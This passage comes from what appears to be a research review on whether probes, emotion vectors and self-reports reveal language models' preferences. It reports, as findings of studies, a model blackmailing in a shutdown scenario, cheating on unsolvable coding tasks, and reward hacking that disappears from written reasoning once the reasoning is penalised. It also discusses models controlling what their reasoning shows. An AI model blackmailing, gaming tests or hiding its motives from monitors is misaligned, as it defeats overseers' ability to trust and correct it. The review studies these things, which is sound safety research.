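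They then had Gemma play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys suffering and finds helpful work disgusting. They reused the 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, added a compliant answer to each request to the conversation as if Gemma had given it, and took the score at the end of the answer. The table shows the average score of the harmful version minus that of the harmless one.

| Probe fitted to | Default assistant | Evil persona |
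|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder processed the same conversation, including the description of Kross, but the encoder's probe still scored the harmless requests higher. This suggests that Gemma's reversal depends on more than a summary of the text. However, the scores reversed clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. In Gemma at the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap shrank toward zero but did not reverse. The encoder's activations also do more than describe the text, since under an instruction to lie, its probe reversed its scores for true and false statements, as Gemma's did.

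The researchers also tested whether a probe fitted only to the default assistant could predict the evil persona's choices. The assistant's and the evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.15, so a probe that always gave the assistant's preferences, whichever character Gemma was playing, should correlate with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.15 too. The actual correlation was +0.24, which is weak, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation, but has the opposite sign. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas, and the probe beat the corresponding baseline each time. The assistant's preference vector also steered the six other personas, moving the chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

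These results suggest that the score depends on what the current character favours, rather than on a fixed set of values in the underlying model. Steering experiments in open conversation also support this. Under the evil persona, positive steering raised another model's rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant, the rating stayed near the bottom of the scale, at 1.02, regardless of steering. A developer who fits a probe to the helpful assistant cannot assume that a high score means the same thing when the model takes on another role.

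The probe also does not switch completely to the new character. In 30 cases, Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to one persona and applied it to another, excluding the assistant. The predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona Gemma was playing, but at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was fitted to. A reading can therefore mostly reflect the wrong character's preferences. The result for Kross may also be fragile, since the earlier report found −0.16 for the same character with a somewhat different set-up.

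Training can also give a model a persona. When the researchers trained Qwen on sadistic replies, the probe fitted to the assistant correlated with the new model's utilities at −0.10, and a probe fitted to the sadistic model correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.05. They used a single training recipe, and the assistant's probe transferred better in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat the baseline for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. The Qwen result is still worrying for safety work, because a model with bad values would probably have acquired them in training rather than from a prompt that states them.

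### Preference, obedience or attention?

Gilg and colleagues argue that the vector does not represent obedience to the prompt, although most of these experiments changed the model's preferences by instructing it to have different ones. If the vector represented obedience, a positive push should make the evil persona choose the harmful task, whichever task's tokens they push. Instead, the persona picks the harmless task when that task's tokens get the positive push, against its instructions. They add that they fitted the probe without any persona prompt, and that the trained characters in Llama had no such prompt to obey. When a model is told to love mathematics and hate cheese, the instructions don't specify what to do with a mathematics problem about cheese, yet the probe tracked how the model resolved the conflict.

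This is a good answer to the simple version of the objection. Gilg and colleagues concede that it does not exclude every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out in the prompt. A reader of the earlier report had similarly suggested that the direction might mark the likely topic of the next part of the text. The author answered that the probe scores each task on its own, outside any choice, but that describes how the probe was fitted and does not address the effect of steering. If steering only made a task stand out more, the model might start on it for reasons that have little to do with preference.

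One way to tell whether steering works through attention or preference is to ask the model which option it would rather avoid. If steering works through attention, the model should name the steered option whether it is asked which option it prefers or which it would avoid. If steering makes the model prefer an option, the model should be less likely to name that option as the one to avoid. The study of hidden valence described below includes this test, though with meaningless options instead of tasks.

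### Emotion representations

To study preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built an activation direction for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". They did not use the model's choices to build these directions, so any match with those choices is more informative than it would be for a probe fitted to them. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, averaged the activations over the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

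To measure the model's preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked it to choose between pairs of them. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion vector was at the tokens naming the activity. The activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

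Steering also changed the model's choices. The researchers steered half of the activities with one emotion vector and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If the scores follow the chess convention, an activity otherwise chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 percent with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with preference strongly predicted the size of its steering effect (r = 0.85).

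The experiment has two limitations. The model only said which activity it would prefer and never had to carry one out. The pushes were also half as long as the average activation, which risks producing unnatural activations. In Gemma, they were at most 6 percent of the average length.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the vectors also affect misconduct. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22 percent of runs of the shutdown scenario and others like it. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate and steering toward "calm" lowered it. Steering had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that had no honest solution. In some runs where desperation increased cheating, the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a reader would have seen no emotional cue.

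However, a stronger emotion reading does not always mean a higher risk of misbehaviour. A moderate push toward anger increased blackmail, but a strong one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early signs of misbehaviour, but researchers imposed the emotional states in these experiments, so the results do not show how often a naturally high reading precedes misconduct.

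The emotion vectors also depend on whose emotion is relevant to the text. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions. In conversations where the user's mood differed from the expected tone of the reply, Sofroniew and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between the readings at the end of the user's message and those just before the reply. The readings just before the reply did predict the emotional content of what Claude then wrote, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers found no sign that the vectors record a lasting emotional state throughout a conversation. As with the preference vector, interpreting a reading requires knowing which character and passage it concerns.

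The arrangement of the vectors is limited evidence of a model's values. The main axis along which they differ correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and two replications found similar results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found 0.72 in a version of Gemma that had no assistant training, so a model can evidently learn which emotions are pleasant from ordinary text, before anyone has trained it to prefer one task over another. Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect choices.

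### Changes that the text does not show

In the experiments so far, the emotional or evaluative content was usually visible in the text as well as in the activations. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the two. They built a vector for valence, or how positive or negative a state is, for each of seven open models from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread.

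The researchers told the model that it was in one of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0", and asked it to describe its experience there. After six visits to each, the model chose which zone to continue in. In the most informative version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the finished conversation through the model again, steering it only while it processed the visits to one zone, and turned the steering off before the choice. The steering could still affect the choice because a language model stores intermediate results for each token it processes (the KV cache) and uses them when it processes later tokens.

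They measured the choice as a margin:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The effect of the hidden steering is the margin m with the steered cache minus m with an ordinary one. In one published session, m rose from 1.78 to 3.53, which raised the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1, although every word of the conversation was the same. The model picked that zone both times, so the change could not be seen from its answer alone.

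Positive steering raised the margin and negative steering lowered it in five of the seven models. When Berg and Kaiser asked the models which zone they would avoid, the effect reversed in all five, as expected if steering changes preference and not just attention. Steering along directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor, had smaller effects.

Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, even though Gilg and colleagues could steer its choices almost completely. The two studies used different vectors, tasks and layers. Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma at layer 31, outside the range where the preference vector worked best. Gemma also tended to avoid any zone that they steered strongly, whatever the direction.

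The experiment shows that activations can carry an influence on a choice that no reader could find in the transcript. The researchers introduced that influence themselves, so the experiment does not show that it arises on its own. It also gives little evidence about whose state the vector represents. When the passages described visits by a woman called Maya, steering on them moved the model's own choice about as much as steering on passages about its own visits. Steering also changed the model's predictions for a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone. The models seem to have treated the zone as good or bad for anyone, rather than remembering how a visit felt to them.

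Training appears to create the link between valence and choice. Berg and Kaiser compared copies of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from successive stages of training. The valence vector hardly changed from the base model onward, but it had almost no effect on the base model's choices. That effect grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. A probe for valence could therefore have worked equally well on the first and last copies, even though valence barely affected the first copy's choices.

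They also gave OLMo tools that could apply steering to its next response or remove it. It removed full-strength negative steering on about 35 percent of turns, compared with 4 to 5 percent for positive steering and 7 percent for random directions. It applied positive steering to itself in 13.5 percent of conversations, not clearly more than the 10 percent in which it tried the tool without having been steered. This test did not hold the text fixed, so OLMo may have been reacting to the tone of its own earlier replies. In one conversation, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and could not say how things were going, and in the same turn called the tool that removed the negative steering.

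## How do a model's own statements compare with its activations and its behaviour?

Language models' statements about themselves do not closely match their behaviour or their activations. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. The two can also differ in language models. Because researchers can read a model's activations, they can also look for mismatches between its statements and its internal computations.

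### Predicting its own behaviour

If a model has information about its own tendencies, it should predict its own behaviour better than other models can. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They scored each set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates.

| What the model saw | Predicting its own behaviour | Predicting AI agents in general |
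|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Its own measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 | Not tested |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Even the models' best predictions about themselves were weak. Noise in the measured rates limits how well any method could do, but the models typically reached less than a third of that limit, even when shown the exact items. When given only a description, some models gave the same denial every time. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted for every exam subject that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0 percent of the time.

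The right-hand column suggests that the useful part of these answers is general knowledge about AI assistants. To test this further, Blandfort and Pawar used other models' answers about themselves to predict the target model's behaviour. The average of those answers correlated with the target's behaviour at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the target's own answers. Part of this difference probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual models' errors. In a one-to-one comparison, which avoids this effect, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's, a difference of only 0.02.

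This would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour is specific to it:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the noise. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the specific share would be 0.56. The actual share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam subjects, where models do badly on the same subjects, but up to about 0.97 on tests of whether an agent violates a policy.

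On the two policy tests, models predicted themselves better (0.11 and 0.22) than they predicted AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). The difference probably comes from the wording of the question rather than from self-knowledge, because the average of other models' answers did equally well (0.24 and 0.21).

Larger models' self-reports did not score clearly higher than those of smaller models. On four tests that suited both groups, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Training a model on its own record can improve its predictions of its behaviour, but it also changes that behaviour.

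A model's own record was also more useful to an outsider than to the model itself. Given the same measured rates, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an analyst, scored 0.28 at predicting the other models, while those models scored 0.19 at predicting themselves.

The study's controls cannot detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, an accurate statement about its ordinary behaviour would be counted as a mistake. The study could therefore understate how accurate the models' statements are.

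### Preferences as incentives

Stated preferences can be highly consistent without affecting how hard a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* started with the fitted utilities described earlier, which accurately predicted held-out choices between outcomes. Most outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country, and the rest were political policies. The researchers then asked whether a model would do better work to bring about an outcome it ranked highly.

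Seven models were told that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, report on a technical incident or translation from Chinese, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which of the two resulting texts was better. They did not see the outcomes, and they saw each pair of texts in both orders.

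If preferences worked as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome should have won most of the time. It won in 51.2 percent of 8,400 pairs, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for that text.

The judges could detect differences in quality when other parts of the prompt changed:

| Text that the researchers compared | With | Share of wins |
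|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The researchers also tested other explanations. A bigger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not produce a bigger advantage, and saving 1,000 lives motivated the models no more than a contest with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays made no difference. The models were not already doing their best, because the appeal to do well led to better essays than a prompt that the preferred outcomes could not beat.

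The appeal is a limited comparison because it is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. It shows that the models could write better, but not that any promised consequence would make them do so. The harmful causes are more informative because they contained no instruction to write badly, yet the texts got worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Some values can therefore affect the quality of a model's work, though the rankings of countries, religions, animals and policies apparently do not.

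A model's answers to a preference questionnaire probably match its behaviour more closely when the behaviour resembles the original questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites earlier research in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice on donations involves comparing outcomes, as the original questionnaire did, while writing a better incident report does not.

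### A rating and a probe at the same token

To compare a model's statement with its activations, researchers need to measure both at the same moment and put them on one scale. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, did this with Google's open model Gemma 4 12B. They measured which motives the model attributes to a character in a story, not the model's own values. The results are still useful because they show how a statement can differ from a reading of the activations, and how hard it is to tell which is wrong.

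In the story, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided. Depending on the ending, Bauer tells no one or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Gemma answered as 200 simulated people for each ending, rating statements about Bauer's motives (duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm) from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree").

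Human participants in earlier studies had rated the same statements. When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma gave higher ratings than they did for concern for others, and lower ratings for self-interest and intent to harm. The ratings alone don't show whether Gemma doesn't infer bad motives or infers them but leaves them out of its answer, perhaps because training discourages it from accusing someone who reports fraud.

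Wu and Shi took both measurements at the token where Gemma was about to give its answer. Instead of letting it pick a number, they used the probability p of each one to calculate an average rating:

R = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 6·p(6)

The internal reading came from linear probes, one per motive, fitted to the model's activations on short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event came in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the type of event.

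They then converted both measurements to the same scale:

position = (x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

Here x is the probe's score or the rating for the story, x₁ is its average for everyday texts that state the motive, and x₀ is its average for texts that state the opposite motive. They treated intent to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. Suppose Gemma gives the duty statements an average rating of 5.5 after texts that mention duty and 3 after texts that mention intent to harm. Then a rating of 5 for Bauer has a position of 0.8.

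| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Wu and Shi found no reliable gap between the ratings and the internal readings for the two malevolent motives, so there was no sign that the ratings hid a harsher judgement. For the benevolent motives, the ratings exceeded the internal readings. With the newspaper ending included, the excess was 0.49 to 0.64 for duty and 0.23 to 0.74 for concern for others. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice and reports more virtue than it represents.

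The excess for duty is convincing partly because it does not depend on the probe. A position above 1 means that Gemma rated Bauer as more dutiful than people in texts that state duty outright, although the story never mentions duty. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Bauer acted from professional duty, the probe's reading rose to between 0.84 and 0.92, about the same as for the everyday texts, and Gemma's rating rose even further above 1.

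The excess in concern for others depends much more on whether the probe detects everything it should. To test the probes, Wu and Shi inserted sentences that implied a motive without stating it. A sentence that gave Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt raised the probe's reading for intent to harm by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. But when the added sentence made Bauer and Schmitt rivals for a position, the self-interest rating rose by 0.50 and the probe's reading by only 0.03.

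The probe may have missed self-interest that the rivalry implied. Gemma computes its rating from the activations at the same token, so those activations must have contained something about the rivalry that affected the answer. If so, the probe's low reading for the original story is only weak evidence that Gemma inferred no self-interest there. The concern-for-others probe may have a similar problem. A sentence about patients at risk raised the rating by 0.27 but the probe's reading by only 0.13. Some of the apparent exaggeration could therefore reflect concern that Gemma represented but the probe didn't detect.

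The finding of no gap for intent to harm also needs some caution. The estimated gaps, −0.12 and −0.15, were both at the very bottom of their 95 percent intervals, which extended up to 0.06, whereas an estimate normally falls well inside its interval. Wu and Shi got similarly small gaps when they changed which motives they treated as opposites, though they acknowledge that a reading near zero rules out a signal only along the direction they probed.

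Steering also gave reason to treat the two kinds of motive differently. Wu and Shi steered Gemma along the difference between its average activations for opposite motives, because pushing along the probe's direction barely changed the ratings until the push was strong enough to stop Gemma from answering with a number. Pushing toward either malevolent motive brought both malevolent ratings to about the human level. The duty rating hardly moved until the push reached 80 percent of the full difference, and then it dropped sharply.

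The steering affected more than one motive at a time. Steering toward intent to harm, for example, also raised Gemma's ratings of self-interest and, oddly, of concern for others. The results therefore confirm that Gemma's ratings depend on information along these directions, but they do not show that each direction represents a single motive.

Four Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings of concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm, and so did five models in the researchers' earlier work. Nobody outside Anthropic can read the Claude models' activations, so it is unknown whether their ratings have the same internal causes.

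### When the question changes the reading

Asking a model about its own state may change that state, a problem that does not arise with Bauer's motives. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. These states are not values, but developers use similar numerical ratings in their welfare assessments, including the interviews with Claude Mythos Preview described earlier.

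Eight open models each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate one of the states from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones.

They built each probe from replies that a model wrote while playing opposite roles, such as a happy and a sad character. They read the probe twice, first averaged over the model's last ordinary reply and then at the token where it began to answer the rating question. If the model's rating reflects how the conversation was going, it should match the first reading.

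The model's ratings of its own states matched the probe scores poorly. When the probe's score before the question was one standard deviation higher, the model's rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For the probe's score at the start of the answer, the increase was 0.09 to 0.33. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probe scores fell.

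Martorell and Bianchi then compared probe scores at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with scores at the same position after the user's real next message. The rating question shifted the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them by the same amount, so the shift does not depend on asking about feelings. The rating question also removed most of the continuity between turns. Scores at the start of consecutive replies normally correlated at 0.50, but scores at the start of the rating answer correlated at only 0.12 with those at the start of the real next reply.

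One possible explanation is that the probes track the passage the model is processing rather than a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues found this pattern for emotion vectors in Claude. If it also holds here, a new question would change the reading, and the model may have no steady level of happiness to report. The rating would still be a poor description of the preceding conversation, which is usually what a welfare assessment is meant to evaluate.

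The probe's score may match the rating more closely after the question partly because the same activations produce both. Steering suggests that the connection is more than a coincidence, since pushing the activations along a state's direction moved its rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. However, the researchers tested random directions for comparison in only the two smallest Llama models, where four of the eight steering effects were larger than any random direction's.

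The ratings were also not specific to what they were meant to measure. If a happiness rating measures happiness, it should follow the happiness probe more closely than the other three. In Llama-3.1-8B, it instead followed the interest probe far more closely (0.77, compared with 0.10 for the happiness probe). Only 9 of the 32 ratings followed their own probe most closely, and chance would give about 8. A more sensitive test found that the match was slightly better than chance.

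Changing whom the question was about made surprisingly little difference. The models' ratings of themselves were associated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings were no better at measuring the state before the question. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and Martorell and Bianchi ran all the models in a compressed form that may have affected both the probes and the answers.

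### Separate directions for words and actions

Self-reports and behaviour may disagree because a questionnaire and a task give the model different text, which could produce different internal states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, addressed this by making the same change to a model's activations in both situations. If one internal disposition toward risk governs what a model says and does, steering it should change both.

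The study tested four open models of seven to eight billion parameters. It measured their behaviour with two games that psychologists use with people. In one, the player turns over cards for a reward but can hit a losing card. In the other, the player earns more by pumping up a balloon but loses the reward if it bursts. Self-reports came from a general personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about willingness to take risks.

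The researchers built steering directions in nine ways, which the table below sorts into four groups. It gives each group's median effect as a multiple of the spread that random directions produced. The researchers counted an effect as real if it was above 3.5 times that spread.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
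| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering the models with directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed how they described themselves but not how they played. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed how they played but not how they described themselves. Stronger steering did not change this pattern.

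Only the game instructions moved both, and most of their effect on behaviour came from the wording. One instruction was to "flip as many cards as possible", so the resulting direction may have represented "give a large number" as much as "take risks". After the researchers removed the parts of the direction related to quantities, wording and answer format, only 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained, and it could no longer be distinguished from the effect of random directions.

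Several directions in a model's activations affect its self-reports, and several others, nearly at right angles to the first set, affect its behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from the behaviour directions everything they shared with the self-report directions, 92 to 97 percent of the effect on behaviour remained.

The separation is less complete later in the computation. When the researchers deleted one group's directions from the model's activations throughout a run, rather than just from the steering vector, another group's effects fell much more. For example, the directions from the models' own choices kept only 40 percent of their effect on behaviour. Different directions may lead to some of the same later steps, including ordinary steps needed to produce an answer.

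The experiment also found little evidence of a general disposition toward risk in the models' behaviour. A direction built from choices in one game had only 7 percent as much effect on the other game as on its own. The models may have separate habits for the card game and the balloon game. If so, a model has no single attitude to risk for its self-report to misdescribe.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a behaviour direction B with a self-report direction S:

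v = (1 − β)·B + s·β·S

The weight β sets how much each contributes, and s is either +1 or −1. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91 percent of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77 percent, so steering could make a model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk. These results do not show how often reports and behaviour diverge in normal use, and each game involved only a single decision rather than a long task.

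### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When this text gives the model's reasons for an action, it serves as a self-report that nobody has to ask for. The model can also use what it writes to work out what to do next, so the text can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. It also avoids some of the problems of asking the model afterwards.

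Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to one model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program so that it passes.

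According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. Google uses this episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

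This was one small run and was not part of any released model. At the end, the model still mentioned almost 64 percent of its hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful for finding them. But it had become a misleading measure of how common hacking was, because mentions could fall without hacking becoming less common.

A model might also deliberately control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores unusually high on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. A high score makes the absence of worrying evidence in a model's reasoning less reassuring, though it does not mean that the model is hiding anything.

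Google could recognise the unmentioned hacks because they left traces in the solutions, but a motive often leaves none. A model might write the same product recommendation because the product suits the user or because the seller rewards recommendations. If the recommendation is reasonable and the model's reasoning omits the real motive, a reader could not identify that motive from the transcript or by checking the result.

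## Do internal readings predict behaviour better than the transcript does?

In the most direct test so far, an AI agent with access to a model's activations predicted the model's behaviour no better than the same agent with only the transcript (the text of the conversation). In some narrower experiments, using activations gave better predictions.

The transcript is the fair baseline because reading it usually takes much less work than recording activations. It is also hard to improve on. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation can contain no more information than the activation does about any fact the conversation itself settles, such as what the user asked for. The activation, in turn, can contain no more information about that fact than the transcript.

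In practice, the NLA's description contains much less information than the transcript. Denamganaï had a judge pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also included slightly altered versions. The baseline was the judge's score when given evidence from an unrelated conversation. The right transcript closed 92 to 100 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, while the NLA's description closed only 12 to 26 percent.

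A tool can also seem to reveal something internal to a model when it is only recovering the original text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, a model that describes activations does just as well when given that text instead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem as a reason such tools are hard to evaluate.

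Activations could still add information about how the model processed the text. If a model refuses a request, the transcript contains every phrase that might have caused the refusal but does not show which one did. Researchers can find out by changing a phrase and checking whether the model still refuses. A tool that identifies the cause from activations should help them predict the result of this test before running it.

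### How CHIVE works

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated pipeline called CHIVE that runs these experiments on a large scale. It starts from a collection of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and has four steps:

1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
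3. An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, carries out 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model applies the question to them to measure how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the investigations with high scores.

One of the prompts asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

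randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake.

Gemma evidently relied more on the names of the parameters than on the arithmetic. When the agent renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57 percent, and with "range" and "offset" in 20 percent. Gemma still got the range wrong 93 percent of the time when it saw the function alone, so the rest of the script made no difference. Adding a comment that explained what the two numbers do lowered the rate only to 73 percent.

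Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15, which excluded borderline cases. Renaming the parameters lowered the error rate from 87 to 3 percent, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are not obviously wrong, because they come from hypotheses the agent thought worth testing.

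### The tools against the transcript

A predictor then read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an NLA, an SAE, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, where an investigator searches for a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. The predictor could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have let it run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

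The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
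| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call, the change from the transcript baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

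Written reasoning did not change the result either. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the transcript alone gave a score of 0.87, and no tool raised it, even though the reasoning did not always reveal the cause of Qwen's behaviour. In one case, Qwen had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. After the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

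### Why the tools did not help

The predictor made some use of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues report in a summary of the study that, for the randomNum mistake, the NLA produced the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor work out that the names had caused the mistake.

In other cases, the NLA made the predictor's estimates worse. Gemma had to use software tools to answer a question about the goals that streamers set on the video platform Twitch. The user had not named a channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing it. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity from memory, and its estimated probability that changing the default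 would affect the choice fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

The NLA tended to push the predictor toward the answer that an edit would have no effect. Karvonen and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on false claims from 74 to 81 percent but lowered it on true claims from 73 to 63 percent, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Their main explanation is that the tools' outputs usually mention both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one causes the other. When they checked the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims, they found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6 percent). Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. But the transcript already contained most of that information, and adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

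### How far the result applies to audits

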